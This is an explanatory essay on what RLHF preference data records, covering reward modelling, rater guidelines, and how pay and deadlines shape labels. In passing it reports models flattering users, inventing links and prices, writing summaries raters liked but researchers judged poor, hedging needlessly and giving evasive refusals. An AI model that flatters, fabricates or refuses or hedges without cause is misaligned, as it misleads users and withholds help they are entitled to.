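# What Human Feedback Data Records, and How Far It Reflects Human Preferences

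## How a comparison becomes training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Companies use it, along with other methods, to turn a language model, which at first only continues text, into a chatbot that answers questions and follows instructions. Usually, a person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. The developer collects thousands of these marks, fits a scoring model to them, and trains the chatbot to write answers that score well. People often say, as shorthand, that the chatbot has learned human preferences.

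Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and applied it to text around 2019. Two papers from OpenAI worked out the standard version. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same steps to requests of many kinds and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Both teams faced the problem that nobody can write a formula for a good answer. But people can tell a good answer from a bad one even when they could not write the good one themselves. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, lists this as one of the main reasons the method works.

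### From two answers to a label

Stiennon and colleagues print a Reddit post by a 20-year-old man who is about to go on what he calls his first date ever. He and the girl, whom he met at a festival a few days earlier, will cycle half an hour to the beach. He is nervous and wants tips. A model trained only to imitate human-written summaries summarized the post as him going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asking what to bring and do. A model trained with RLHF mentioned that this is his first date, that they are cycling, and that he is nervous and excited, and ended its summary with a thank-you.

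The raters' task was to pick the summary that better conveys the post to someone who cannot read it. There is a good case for choosing the RLHF summary, because the other one leaves out that the man has never been on a date. But the other one is shorter, and it keeps the detail of how recently the two met. If a rater marks the RLHF summary as better, the dataset records the post, both summaries and the rater's choice, but not the reason for it. The label is the same whether the rater noticed the missing fact, liked the friendlier tone or simply preferred the longer text.

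Projects collect comparisons in different ways. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues showed each rater between four and nine answers at once and asked for a ranking. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. Those 36 comparisons are not separate judgements, because they all come from one person's ranking. When the team shuffled the comparisons into the data as if they were independent, the scoring model overfitted after a single pass: it fitted its training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. The team solved this by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together. A dataset's number of comparisons can therefore overstate how many separate judgements it contains.

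In some interfaces, raters also mark how much better the winner is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, with no option for a tie. According to Lambert, the developers still reduced these grades to a winner and a loser before training, so the training data did not distinguish a barely preferred answer from a strongly preferred one. Both answers may also be wrong, since the winner only has to be preferred to the other answer.

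### From labels to a score

A label covers two particular answers, while training requires a verdict on millions of new ones. The reward model fills this gap. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a language model by removing the last layer, which picks the next word, and training the rest to output a single number for any prompt and answer. No rater ever supplies such a number. It comes out of the comparisons by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score rA and answer B the score rB, then

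P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

With equal scores the gap is 0, exp(0) is 1, and the probability is 1/2, or 50%. With a gap of 1.10, exp(−1.10) is about 0.33, and 1/1.33 gives 75%. With a gap of 2.20 the probability is 90%. Each further 1.10 points triples the odds, from even to 3 to 1 and then to 9 to 1, which is why the papers call the gap the "log odds" that a rater will choose one answer over the other. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 5.2 and 3.0 give the same probability as scores of 0.2 and −2.0, and a single score has no meaning until someone fixes a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that answers written by their own raters averaged 0.

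To fit the reward model to the labels, developers use the formula to calculate the probability that the model assigns to the answer the rater chose in each comparison. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. In the example, the penalty is 0.69 if the model scores both summaries equally. If the model scores the RLHF summary 2.20 higher, the penalty is 0.11 when the rater chose that summary and 2.30 when the rater chose the other. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty across all comparisons. If 100 raters judged this pair and 75 chose the RLHF summary, the penalty would be lowest at a gap of 1.10. That gap could reflect either a mild leaning shared by all the raters or a split between two camps. Developers rarely collect 100 labels on one pair, so in practice the model has to estimate the gap from which answers won in similar pairs.

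Whatever tends to accompany winning responses raises the score, whether or not it was the rater's reason for choosing them, so things nobody asked about can affect the score. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the same material, Lambert lists what this one number has to reflect: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, taste, the rater's culture and the rating interface.

The last stage needs no raters at all. Ouyang and colleagues fed their model 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. The model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and a standard algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO) made high-scoring answers more probable. A correction keeps the model from wandering too far in search of points:

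Reward = r − β · log(p_new / p_old)

Here r is the reward model's score, p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, p_old is the probability it gave before this stage, and β sets the strength of the correction. For example, if β is 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as probable loses 0.23 points, which is roughly the gap between two answers when 56% of raters would prefer the higher-scoring one. The correction matters because the reward model was trained only on the kinds of text that raters compared, so its scores are unreliable on very different text.

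Judged by raters' choices, the procedure worked very well. In the Reddit study, raters preferred a small RLHF model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned by imitation. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it started from, in 85% of cases. These tests use the same kind of rater choice as the training did, so they are good evidence that the models produce what raters choose, but weaker evidence that the answers are better in any other sense. Some evidence of other improvement comes from tasks where an answer should contain only information from the supplied text. On these tasks, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

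### What it takes to call the result a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that questions whether RLHF data reflects genuine preferences, set out three assumptions behind the usual description:

- The rater has a preference between the answers.
- The task captures that preference.
- Where raters disagree, combining their labels recovers a common signal.

In their view, how far each of these holds depends on the material. Where one answer is clearly better, as in many RLHF tasks, raters probably do have a preference and the mark probably records it. A rater who has never thought about the right tone for controversial advice may form a view on the spot. Some exchanges, such as a routine greeting, give raters little reason to prefer either answer, but the interface still requires a mark.

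Ghafouri and colleagues object mainly to the order in which the field has taken up these problems. A large literature deals with combining labels from people who disagree, but it mostly assumes that the labels are preferences. They draw on measurement theory's distinction between reliability, which is getting the same result again, and validity, which is measuring what one set out to measure.

A bathroom scale, for example, is unreliable if it reads 68, 74 and 71 kilograms when the same person steps on it three times within a minute. If its errors are random, though, the average of many readings will come close to the true weight. A scale that always reads 74 for a person who weighs 71 is perfectly reliable, but averaging a thousand readings would not reduce its 3-kilogram error. Even an accurate scale would not show whether someone is getting fitter, because weight is different from fitness.

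Combining labels from several raters reduces random errors but keeps any bias the raters share. The agreement rates that developers publish therefore mainly measure reliability. Pairs of raters who trained InstructGPT gave the same label 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guesses on a two-way choice. Ouyang and colleagues also split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the left-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. This suggests that the labels contain something that carries over from one rater to another, but the figures don't show what it is. For instance, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, will be very consistent but will measure the wrong thing if the developer had emotional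 support in mind.

Validity also depends on whose standard the label is supposed to meet, since a label can accurately record what the developer wants but poorly reflect what the user wants or what the rater personally thinks. Both OpenAI papers are explicit about the standard they used. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgement and hired raters because they could not make all the comparisons themselves. Raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, a good result by that standard and slightly above the 73% agreement among researchers. The InstructGPT raters used written guidelines to help them work out what the user who wrote the prompt had wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that a rater's reading may differ from what the user meant. They describe the outcome as alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers,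 rather than to "human values" in general.

### Where the feedback comes from

Contracted raters produced the data in both studies. OpenAI hired about 40 people for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI, chose them with a screening test and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The labelling business has since grown. According to Lambert, a smaller contract for preference data costs about $500,000 and can run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and buyers expect to discard much of the early batches. Contracted raters can follow detailed rules and spend time on a long answer, but they mostly judge replies to other people's questions.

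Volunteers on public comparison sites ask their own questions. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a visitor types a request, sees answers from two models and votes for one or declares a tie. The site is best known for ranking models, but developers also train models on its votes. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), reports on language models from the chip maker NVIDIA, both describe reward models trained partly on Arena votes and partly on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human comparisons released by NVIDIA. Volunteers know what they meant by their questions, while contracted raters have to guess what the writer meant. However, volunteers get no instructions on what counts as better, and it is not known how closely people who vote on chatbots for fun resemble everyone else.

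The least informative feedback comes from product users who give a single answer a thumbs up or thumbs down. With no second answer to compare, the rating has no fixed reference point, and it comes only from users who choose to click. EU law requires AI companies to summarise what they train on, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that chats users flag with these buttons may be used in training. Products also sometimes show a user two answers side by side, as ChatGPT has done, which yields a proper comparison under everyday conditions. Lambert considers it still an open question whether labels from paid work apply to people using a chatbot for their own purposes.

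Feedback can also be automated. In mathematics and programming, software can compare the result with a known answer or run the code. For open-ended tasks, a language model can replace the human rater, often using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria to score one by one.

In 2026, human comparisons are one of these ingredients, and their share varies by developer. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), another NVIDIA report, describes a general training stage that mixes RLHF with automatic checks. NVIDIA then trains a specialised copy of the model mainly with RLHF, using newly collected preference data and scores averaged over rubrics. The Super model learns from this copy on 20% of its prompts in one later stage and 30% in the next. The Chinese company DeepSeek has moved further from human labels. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the conventional reward model with rubrics and a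 model that reasons before giving a verdict, and reports needing only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 still lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's crowd workers, but its EU summary gives no amounts for preference data and names no such dataset. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions data from vendors, professionals, users and other models, but not comparisons. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives both companies' summaries a D+ for usefulness. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference labels in the latest models is unknown, and no open model has yet been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected the data.

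## What the guidelines tell raters to prefer

Contracted raters usually work from written guidelines that explain what counts as a better answer. The developer writes or approves these guidelines, and may train raters until their choices match its own. The developer's view of a good answer can therefore influence the labels when it chooses raters, instructs them, answers their questions about hard cases, checks their work and decides whom to keep. Early papers from OpenAI and Anthropic describe these steps in detail, and the two companies made nearly opposite choices.

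### OpenAI's early projects

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers outsourced the labelling to Scale AI, providing written instructions and about 100 of their own comparisons as examples. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the raters still judged something other than what the researchers had in mind. The raters liked summaries that copied passages from the original, and the models learned to write summaries that raters thought were good but researchers thought were fairly poor.

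For the Reddit study, Stiennon and colleagues kept much closer contact with their raters. Their instructions list six qualities of a good summary, in descending order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. The researchers set no fixed rule for weighing these qualities against each other and expected raters to learn how through practice and feedback. In the beach-date example, raters following this order should choose the RLHF summary, even if they personally prefer the shorter one. The RLHF summary includes the fact that this is the man's first date, which is part of the post's essence, ranked first, while the other summary's brevity counts under conciseness, ranked fifth.

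Ongoing feedback then brought raters' judgments closer to the researchers'. Each rater got 10–20% of their questions from a shared pool, so the team could show raters where they disagreed with others. The researchers sometimes did the task too, and measured how often each rater agreed with them. They ran a chat room and office hours, held occasional video calls to discuss disagreements, and fired the lowest-performing raters. Discussion seems to have greatly increased agreement even among the researchers, who agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed, against 65% to 80% of the others, depending on difficulty. Some of that increase may come from noticing mistakes and some from settling on a convention, and the figures don't show how much comes from each. Leaving out data from raters with lower agreement rates did not improve the reward model.

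The standard also varied with the material. For news articles, the researchers asked raters to care less about flowing sentences, so that they would not mark down the dataset's human-written summaries, which had started out as bullet points. A choppy summary could therefore lose a comparison on Reddit posts but win one on news articles, even if the rater's own taste stayed the same.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues applied their standard before the work began. Their screening test had four parts:

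- Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
- Candidates ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers again compared the results with their own.
- Candidates wrote answers to delicate requests, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

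The researchers looked for candidates who agreed with them about 75% of the time and earned a writing grade of 6, but they treated both as soft limits and made the final choice subjectively. A candidate who disagreed with them on one comparison in three would have scored 67%, below the agreement limit, even after reading the answers carefully.

The screening may have mattered less than it seems. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without giving them the test, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened raters. But the difference between the two models was large, so screening could still matter when outputs are closer in quality.

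Before ranking any answers, raters gave each one an overall score and then answered a series of yes-or-no questions, based on the researchers' concerns, about whether it contained sexual content, gave harmful advice, expressed a moral judgement, or would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. For borderline cases, the guidelines told raters to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help. That test is reasonable for a company selling a general-purpose assistant, but a person who wanted a co-author or someone to argue with might choose differently.

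Ouyang and colleagues wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions about edge cases. For this reason, they write that they were aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by proxy to those of OpenAI.

### One pair of answers under two sets of priorities

Ouyang and colleagues told raters to prefer different things depending on what the labels were for. When collecting training data, they asked raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final tests, they asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what they really cared about. They had not trained the model that way because it would have had to learn to refuse some requests, which raised questions they left for later, such as how to stop it from refusing innocent ones and how to allow for the different risks of different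 applications.

The rule for the final tests had an exception. Raters were to prefer a slightly less truthful or harmless answer if it was much more helpful and the task was not in a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

An invented example shows how this can affect a label. A user took ibuprofen two hours ago, still has a headache, and asks whether it is all right to take paracetamol too. Answer A is a plain yes, with the usual adult dose, the minimum gap between doses, the daily maximum, and a warning that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol. Answer B explains that most adults can take the two together but that liver disease can make paracetamol risky. It recommends asking a pharmacist first and gives no doses.

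If helpfulness comes first, A wins because it does more to solve the user's problem. If harmlessness comes first, B has the advantage, since following A could harm a reader with liver disease. The exception does not cover medical advice, so B wins even though A is much more helpful and perhaps only slightly less safe. If the user had asked about a wine stain and B had merely recommended a dry cleaner, A could have won under the exception.

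The rater could think A more complete and B more careful on both occasions, and still mark A in the first project and B in the second. Suppose that 90 of 100 raters follow the rule each time. A reward model fitted to the first set of labels would then score A 2.20 points above B, and a chatbot trained with it would learn to give doses. Fitting to the second set would reverse the gap, and the chatbot would learn to send people to the pharmacist instead. Someone who saw only the labels might conclude that the public had become more cautious.

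The switch also makes InstructGPT's success in the final tests a little more impressive, because raters working under one order of priorities approved of a model trained under another. But most requests to the model were for things like stories and lists of ideas, where the two orders probably lead to the same choice.

### Anthropic's looser approach

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tested a training method without defining "helpful" and "harmless". They mostly let raters interpret the words as they saw fit, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as useful as a smaller dataset with tighter checks.

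About 20 people on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, had produced around 80% of the data. The researchers read their conversations with the model and kept working with those who wrote well and varied their topics, guessing that they would also judge answers well. The researchers did not select raters for agreement, and later found that raters and researchers made the same choice only about 63% of the time.

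Bai and colleagues avoided the usual check, which measures raters against "golden" labels produced by researchers, for a practical reason. Their raters made up their own conversations, and the more sophisticated a conversation became, the harder it was to choose between the answers. When raters reviewed one another's choices, those who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Selecting for agreement might have excluded the raters who were testing the model hardest.

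The raters still got a good deal of guidance. The instructions told them to reward answers that were honest as well as helpful, and to be suspicious of statistics and web links. They also included worked examples with verdicts. In one, a user asks the cost of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta, and the assistant, which has no internet access, quotes $317. The instructions called this a terrible response that raters should never reward. They rated a bare admission that the assistant can't look up the price as good, and an admission with a rough estimate as better. This gave raters a policy for questions a chatbot cannot answer, even if they had never thought about how it should handle them.

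The team also discussed difficult cases with its regular raters on Slack. One message suggested asking the model for vital information and treating factual errors in the reply as harmful. A rater who had taken "harmful" to mean offensive or dangerous might well choose differently after reading it. So Anthropic left more to its raters than OpenAI did, but the raters' interpretations were not entirely their own. However, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) points out that thin instructions can leave raters unsure whether to apply the company's standard, the community's or their own.

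Anthropic collected labels on harm in a separate task, in which raters tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then marked which of two answers they thought more harmful. It would be odd to call the marked answer the rater's preference, and to train a harmless model, the developer has to treat it as the rejected answer. Meta's Llama 2 project also had separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety.

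### Rater guides in 2026

These papers are now several years old, and the business has become more formal. According to Lambert, the buyer and the labelling company first sign a contract, then agree on detailed written instructions that cover priorities and corner cases, and use the first weeks of deliveries to adjust how raters apply them.

Some of OpenAI's recent guides have leaked. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. For each request, they summarise what the user seems to want, then rate and critique several answers. A box above the request sometimes summarises what the user has asked ChatGPT for in the past, which gives these contractors more information than InstructGPT's raters had. According to one guide, answers should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm" in style. Other documents show contractors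 training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as a person.

The contractor therefore has to decide where warmth turns into flattery, and may have to give a low rating to an answer they would enjoy. OpenAI has good reason to ask for this, since plaintiffs in several lawsuits allege that an excessively flattering earlier model contributed to suicides. But a low rating for a gushing answer is evidence of what OpenAI wants from ChatGPT, and only weak evidence that people dislike being flattered.

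OpenAI also has contractors who review other contractors' work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports dismissals for having an AI do the task, which one contractor described as pretty much the only thing that gets people removed quickly. This does not suggest that OpenAI routinely dismisses people whose ratings are out of line, although three contractors are too few to represent more than ten thousand.

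Screening raters by agreement continues elsewhere. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had 16 raters compare long AI-written reports. Before starting, each rater had to match the researchers' choices on at least 16 of 20 practice pairs, then pass a follow-up discussion. The stated aim was to give raters a common understanding of the four criteria without imposing a single correct taste. The test cannot fully separate understanding from taste, because a candidate who understands the criteria but weighs them differently from the researchers can also fail. The project improved on the older datasets by having raters write one to three sentences on the main reason for each choice.

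The labelling company Mercor, which supplies contractors for work on ChatGPT, offers clients an undated template, *Example RLHF guidelines*. It tells raters that the project's aim is to understand which responses people prefer and why, then instructs them to rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, "in that order". Because the template fixes this order, data collected with it could not show whether people care more about helpfulness than about accuracy, though it could show which of two answers raters found more helpful.

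Guidelines can also tell raters to disregard some features of an answer. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), raters compared answers in a spreadsheet that displayed formatting as raw symbols, and were told not to let headings, bullet points or bold text influence them. This makes sense if the aim is to compare the content of the answers, but chatbot users see the finished layout and may care about it a good deal.

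### How much difference the guidelines make

The cleanest test of how guidelines affect labels would be to give similar raters the same pairs of answers with different guidelines and count how many labels changed. Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of this in 2022. Anthropic's next papers offer some indirect evidence, because the company changed its instructions between projects.

Bai and colleagues had found in an earlier paper that their harmless model often gave evasive stock replies on sensitive subjects. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), they asked raters to prefer harmless answers that engaged with the request and explained the problem. They again compared a model trained to be both helpful and harmless with one trained only to be helpful, and the two models' harmlessness scores were much closer than before. The researchers suspected that the new instruction had lowered the evasive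 model's score and raised the helpful-only model's. But they had also built the models differently, and raters wrote new conversations, so the instruction may not account for the whole change.

The same instruction affected the harmlessness results in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023). Raters were to penalise evasiveness whenever both answers were harmless, so some models that had become less helpful also scored worse on harmlessness. The paper's harmlessness scores therefore partly measure willingness to engage, and a reader who took them at face value could mistake a less forthcoming model for a more dangerous one.

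Guidelines can also have unintended effects. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and InstructGPT sometimes hedged unnecessarily. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately, citing unknowns such as the size of the cannonball and the material of the pumpkin. The researchers thought the pumpkin would very likely explode. They suspected that their instruction had contributed to the hedging, because raters had rewarded it and the reward model had learned to do the same.

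*AIR* (2025) reports a more controlled comparison, but with an AI model in place of human raters. The researchers had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score four answers to each request with no guidelines, with general ones, or with detailed ones written by AI for each kind of task. They then trained chatbots on the resulting comparisons and tested them on standard benchmarks. General guidelines made almost no difference, and detailed ones lowered the average result by 0.9 points. The researchers attribute this to a checklist narrowing what the judge pays attention to. Human raters may respond differently. The experiment also measured the quality of the chatbots, which could stay the same even if many labels changed.

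### The case for shaping the labels

Developers could fairly reply that guidelines are supposed to influence labels. A rater's personal taste is of little use to the person who asked the question. Without a common standard, one rater may reward brevity and another detail, and the reward model has to fit both. Guidelines can also protect people who have no say in the comparison, such as the potential victim of a scam the user wants help with. Developers can also use them to favor accuracy when a confident falsehood would please the reader more.

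Some evidence suggests that instructions help people and machines do a defined task better. Stiennon and colleagues got closer agreement with their raters than the 2019 project had, although they also changed other parts of the process. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), AI models labelled items in text much more accurately on every dataset when they had the guidelines written for human annotators. But that kind of labelling can be checked against correct answers. When raters must decide how much caution to trade for completeness, the guidelines define the correct answer, so closer agreement with them shows only that raters have understood what the developer wants.

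This reply works well for a company that wants its chatbot to behave in a particular way and says so, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. It also means giving up the simplest version of the claim that the model learns what people prefer. A label is closer to a rater's estimate of what the developer would choose when the guidelines cover the point at issue, and the rater's own taste has more influence when they don't. Developers do not always foresee which points will matter. Flattery, for example, is a bias that Lambert says people often would not think to include in labelling criteria.

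Even when an instruction is clear, raters' labels do not always reflect it. Bai and colleagues warned their raters that the assistant often invented websites, yet raters often preferred answers with links that did not work. The researchers had not expected much fact-checking, but they note that a dead link is probably one of the easiest falsehoods to catch. Raters only had to click on it, but even that takes time, and most of the data came from MTurk raters, whom Anthropic paid by the task.

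## How pay, time limits and monitoring affect judgements

Comparing two long answers may take a rater more than ten minutes if they open every link and look up every claim, but only three if they read both quickly and pick the one that sounds better. The dataset stores the two labels in the same way. The quicker rater is not necessarily lazy or dishonest, because the job may not allow more thorough work. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. In rating work, it means settling for a judgement that is good enough to submit, and pay, deadlines and checks largely determine how good that has to be.

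### What it costs a rater to check facts

Suppose a company pays $1 per comparison. A rater who spends 3 minutes skimming each pair of answers completes 20 comparisons an hour and earns $20. A rater who spends 12 minutes checking the facts in each pair completes 5 and earns $5. Checking therefore costs the rater $15 an hour, unless the company audits the work and catches the skimmer's errors.

Even then, the penalty has to be large. Say that skimming leads to the wrong label in one comparison out of five, or 4 an hour, while checking always leads to the right one. If the company audited every comparison and withheld the $1 for each error, the skimmer would still earn $16 an hour. Checking pays only if

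20 × e × a × L > 15

where e is the share of skimmed comparisons that are wrong, a is the share of comparisons the company audits, and L is the number of dollars the rater loses for each error caught. If e is 0.2 and the company audits one comparison in ten, L has to be more than $37.50. A fine of that size would be absurd for a $1 task, but a suspension could easily cost as much, since a skimmer with no access to work loses $20 an hour.

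Auditing also depends on the auditors finding the errors. An auditor who skims will probably miss the same false claim as the rater, and raters may soon notice that nobody checks the claims. Some raters will still look things up at their own expense because they want to do the job well.

### Why agreement scores reward guessing

A cheaper way to monitor raters is to give several of them the same pair of answers and see who differs from the rest. This works well against people who click at random, because their agreement rate soon falls well below the usual level.

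Scoring raters by how often they agree works less well when one rater has noticed something the others missed. A rater might follow a link in answer A, find that it is dead, and decide that B is better, but suspect that 70% of the other raters will choose A without clicking the link. By that estimate, marking A has a 70% chance of matching another rater, compared with 30% for B. If the score affects future work, the rater has a reason to mark A despite believing that B is better. When many raters think this way, agreement goes up even though the labels contain less of what they found out.

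*How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, by Varsha Bansal for the Guardian (2025), reports the account of a worker at GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rate the output of Google's AI products. The worker said that raters who disagreed about a case held a meeting to settle it, in which "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Another worker, a business expert who had worked for the platform Outlier, complained that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down a response. The expert said that managers suggested doing more good tasks to raise the average instead of dealing with the appeal. Neither account shows how common such problems are.

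### Random carelessness and shared shortcuts

Careless labels do the most damage when raters are careless in the same way. Suppose careful raters would choose answer A over B 75% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.10 points in the reward model's scores. If 40% of the labels come from people who pick at random, A's share drops to 65% and the gap to 0.62. The reward model underestimates the difference but still puts A ahead. If those people instead all choose B because it looks more thorough at a glance, A's share drops to 45%, and the reward model puts B ahead by 0.20.

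Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this reasoning to stress. They hypothesise that a rater under sustained strain may reward different things from a rested one. People on the same project often share deadlines and workloads, so their judgements could shift in the same direction, and averaging their labels would not remove the shift. This hypothesis is hard to test because preference datasets usually contain nothing about workload, breaks or time on task. Most public evidence of psychological strain also comes from content moderators, who look at disturbing material, and much less comes from people who compare answers.

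### Experiments on pay, time and fatigue

The best evidence that pay affects care comes from experiments on tasks with a known correct answer. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) randomly assigned 800 online workers to four payment schemes and gave them a spot-the-difference task. Workers on the higher base rate gave more correct answers than those on the lower one (p = 0.030, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if pay had no effect). The researchers suspected that workers wanted to make sure the company accepted their work. This fits the audit example, because better-paid workers lose more money when their work is rejected.

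*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023) compared the effects of pay and instructions. In the study, 307 people labelled images under clear rules, incomplete rules or a vague standard. Some received a flat £4.50, and others could earn a further £3 for accuracy. People with clear rules were 14% more accurate than those with the vague standard, while the bonus improved accuracy by only 3%. The group with both clear rules and the bonus was the most accurate, at about 87%, but also the slowest, at 3.4 seconds per image. This was 32% longer than the fastest group, which had neither.

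Spending money on instructions rather than bonuses seems reasonable for labelling images, but less so for comparisons of chatbot answers in which the guidelines themselves define what is correct.

Other studies of pay have had mixed results. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022), a paper on a toolkit for collecting data from online workers, cites some that found higher pay improved quality, one that found it helped only up to a point, and several that found no difference. Workers' answers to a survey for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) suggest a possible reason. They reported putting more effort into tasks with higher pay or a bonus, but one added that extremely high rates cause rushing, because workers try to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them. *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (2021) argues that low pay can cause rushing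 too, when someone with rent due accepts a badly paid task and spends less time on it to make up for the rate.

The experiments on time limits are more reassuring. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges at first had 60 seconds per question. Some of those who also read arguments about the answers said this was too short, so the researchers allowed 90 seconds for half of the next round. Accuracy rose only very slightly. After also trying 120 seconds, they concluded that reading time was probably not what limited these judges' accuracy. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) limited how long workers could look at an image, and found that their accuracy remained good and their effort steady throughout the task.

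So a deadline does not necessarily make a judgement worse. But these experiments did not test whether people judge better when they have time to look things up. Another 30 seconds with the same text may help little, while ten minutes might be enough to find out that a chatbot has given the wrong dose of a drug.

Companies can easily record how long a rater takes, but this is a rough guide to quality. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) examined tasks in which workers matched names in a text to the right web entries. Very fast and very slow judgements were less accurate. In between, workers who spent longer did better on some items, worse on others, and about the same on the rest. A worker may need to open the page to check an ambiguous name such as "Southern Avenue", but not a clear one. Companies can therefore use time logs to help identify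 someone who takes five seconds over everything, but not to tell whether a seven-minute label is more careful than a four-minute one.

Evidence on fatigue is weaker because it comes from observation rather than an experiment. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students as they labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. The students' agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of them also increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which may mean that they had stopped thinking about each tweet. All three sped up, but mostly well before agreement fell sharply, and speed did not predict agreement on individual tweets.

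Agreement was much more closely related to when the students worked. On tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another, kappa was 0.98, compared with 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues note that later batches coincided with university deadlines, so the students spread the work over more days. The near-perfect agreement within a minute could also mean that the students were sitting together and talking, although the paper describes their work as independent. If so, the early figures would be too high, and the decline would be weaker evidence of fatigue.

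### What US data workers report

Experiments like these show how pay and time can affect judgements, but not the conditions raters work under. The most detailed US figures on those conditions come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 labelling companies and earned a median of $15 an hour.

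The union recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to reply, and the percentages may not apply to the whole workforce. The respondents also did different jobs, such as rating search results, moderating content and evaluating chatbots. The survey is better evidence that certain conditions exist than of how common they are among people who compare answers.

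Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of this group said the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. A former Outlier worker described having five minutes to read an essay-length piece, grade it and write feedback. The worker also said that on some projects, a task expired after an hour and anyone who had not finished earned nothing.

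Raters paid by the hour can still be under pressure to work quickly. A rater at the labelling company Telus said it paid only for the estimated time, so ten minutes spent on a video with a five-minute estimate earned five minutes' pay. At $14 an hour, a rate that other Telus raters mentioned, a rater who took ten minutes to do that task carefully would effectively earn $7 an hour.

Only 14% of respondents thought the company's standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, while 50% called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Suspensions had affected 31% of respondents, 88% of whom received no pay while suspended. In the $1 example, the risk of suspension makes checking facts worthwhile. But raters who don't know what triggers a suspension may not know whether to slow down or speed up, and if speed is the only target they can see, they have good reason to prioritize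 it.

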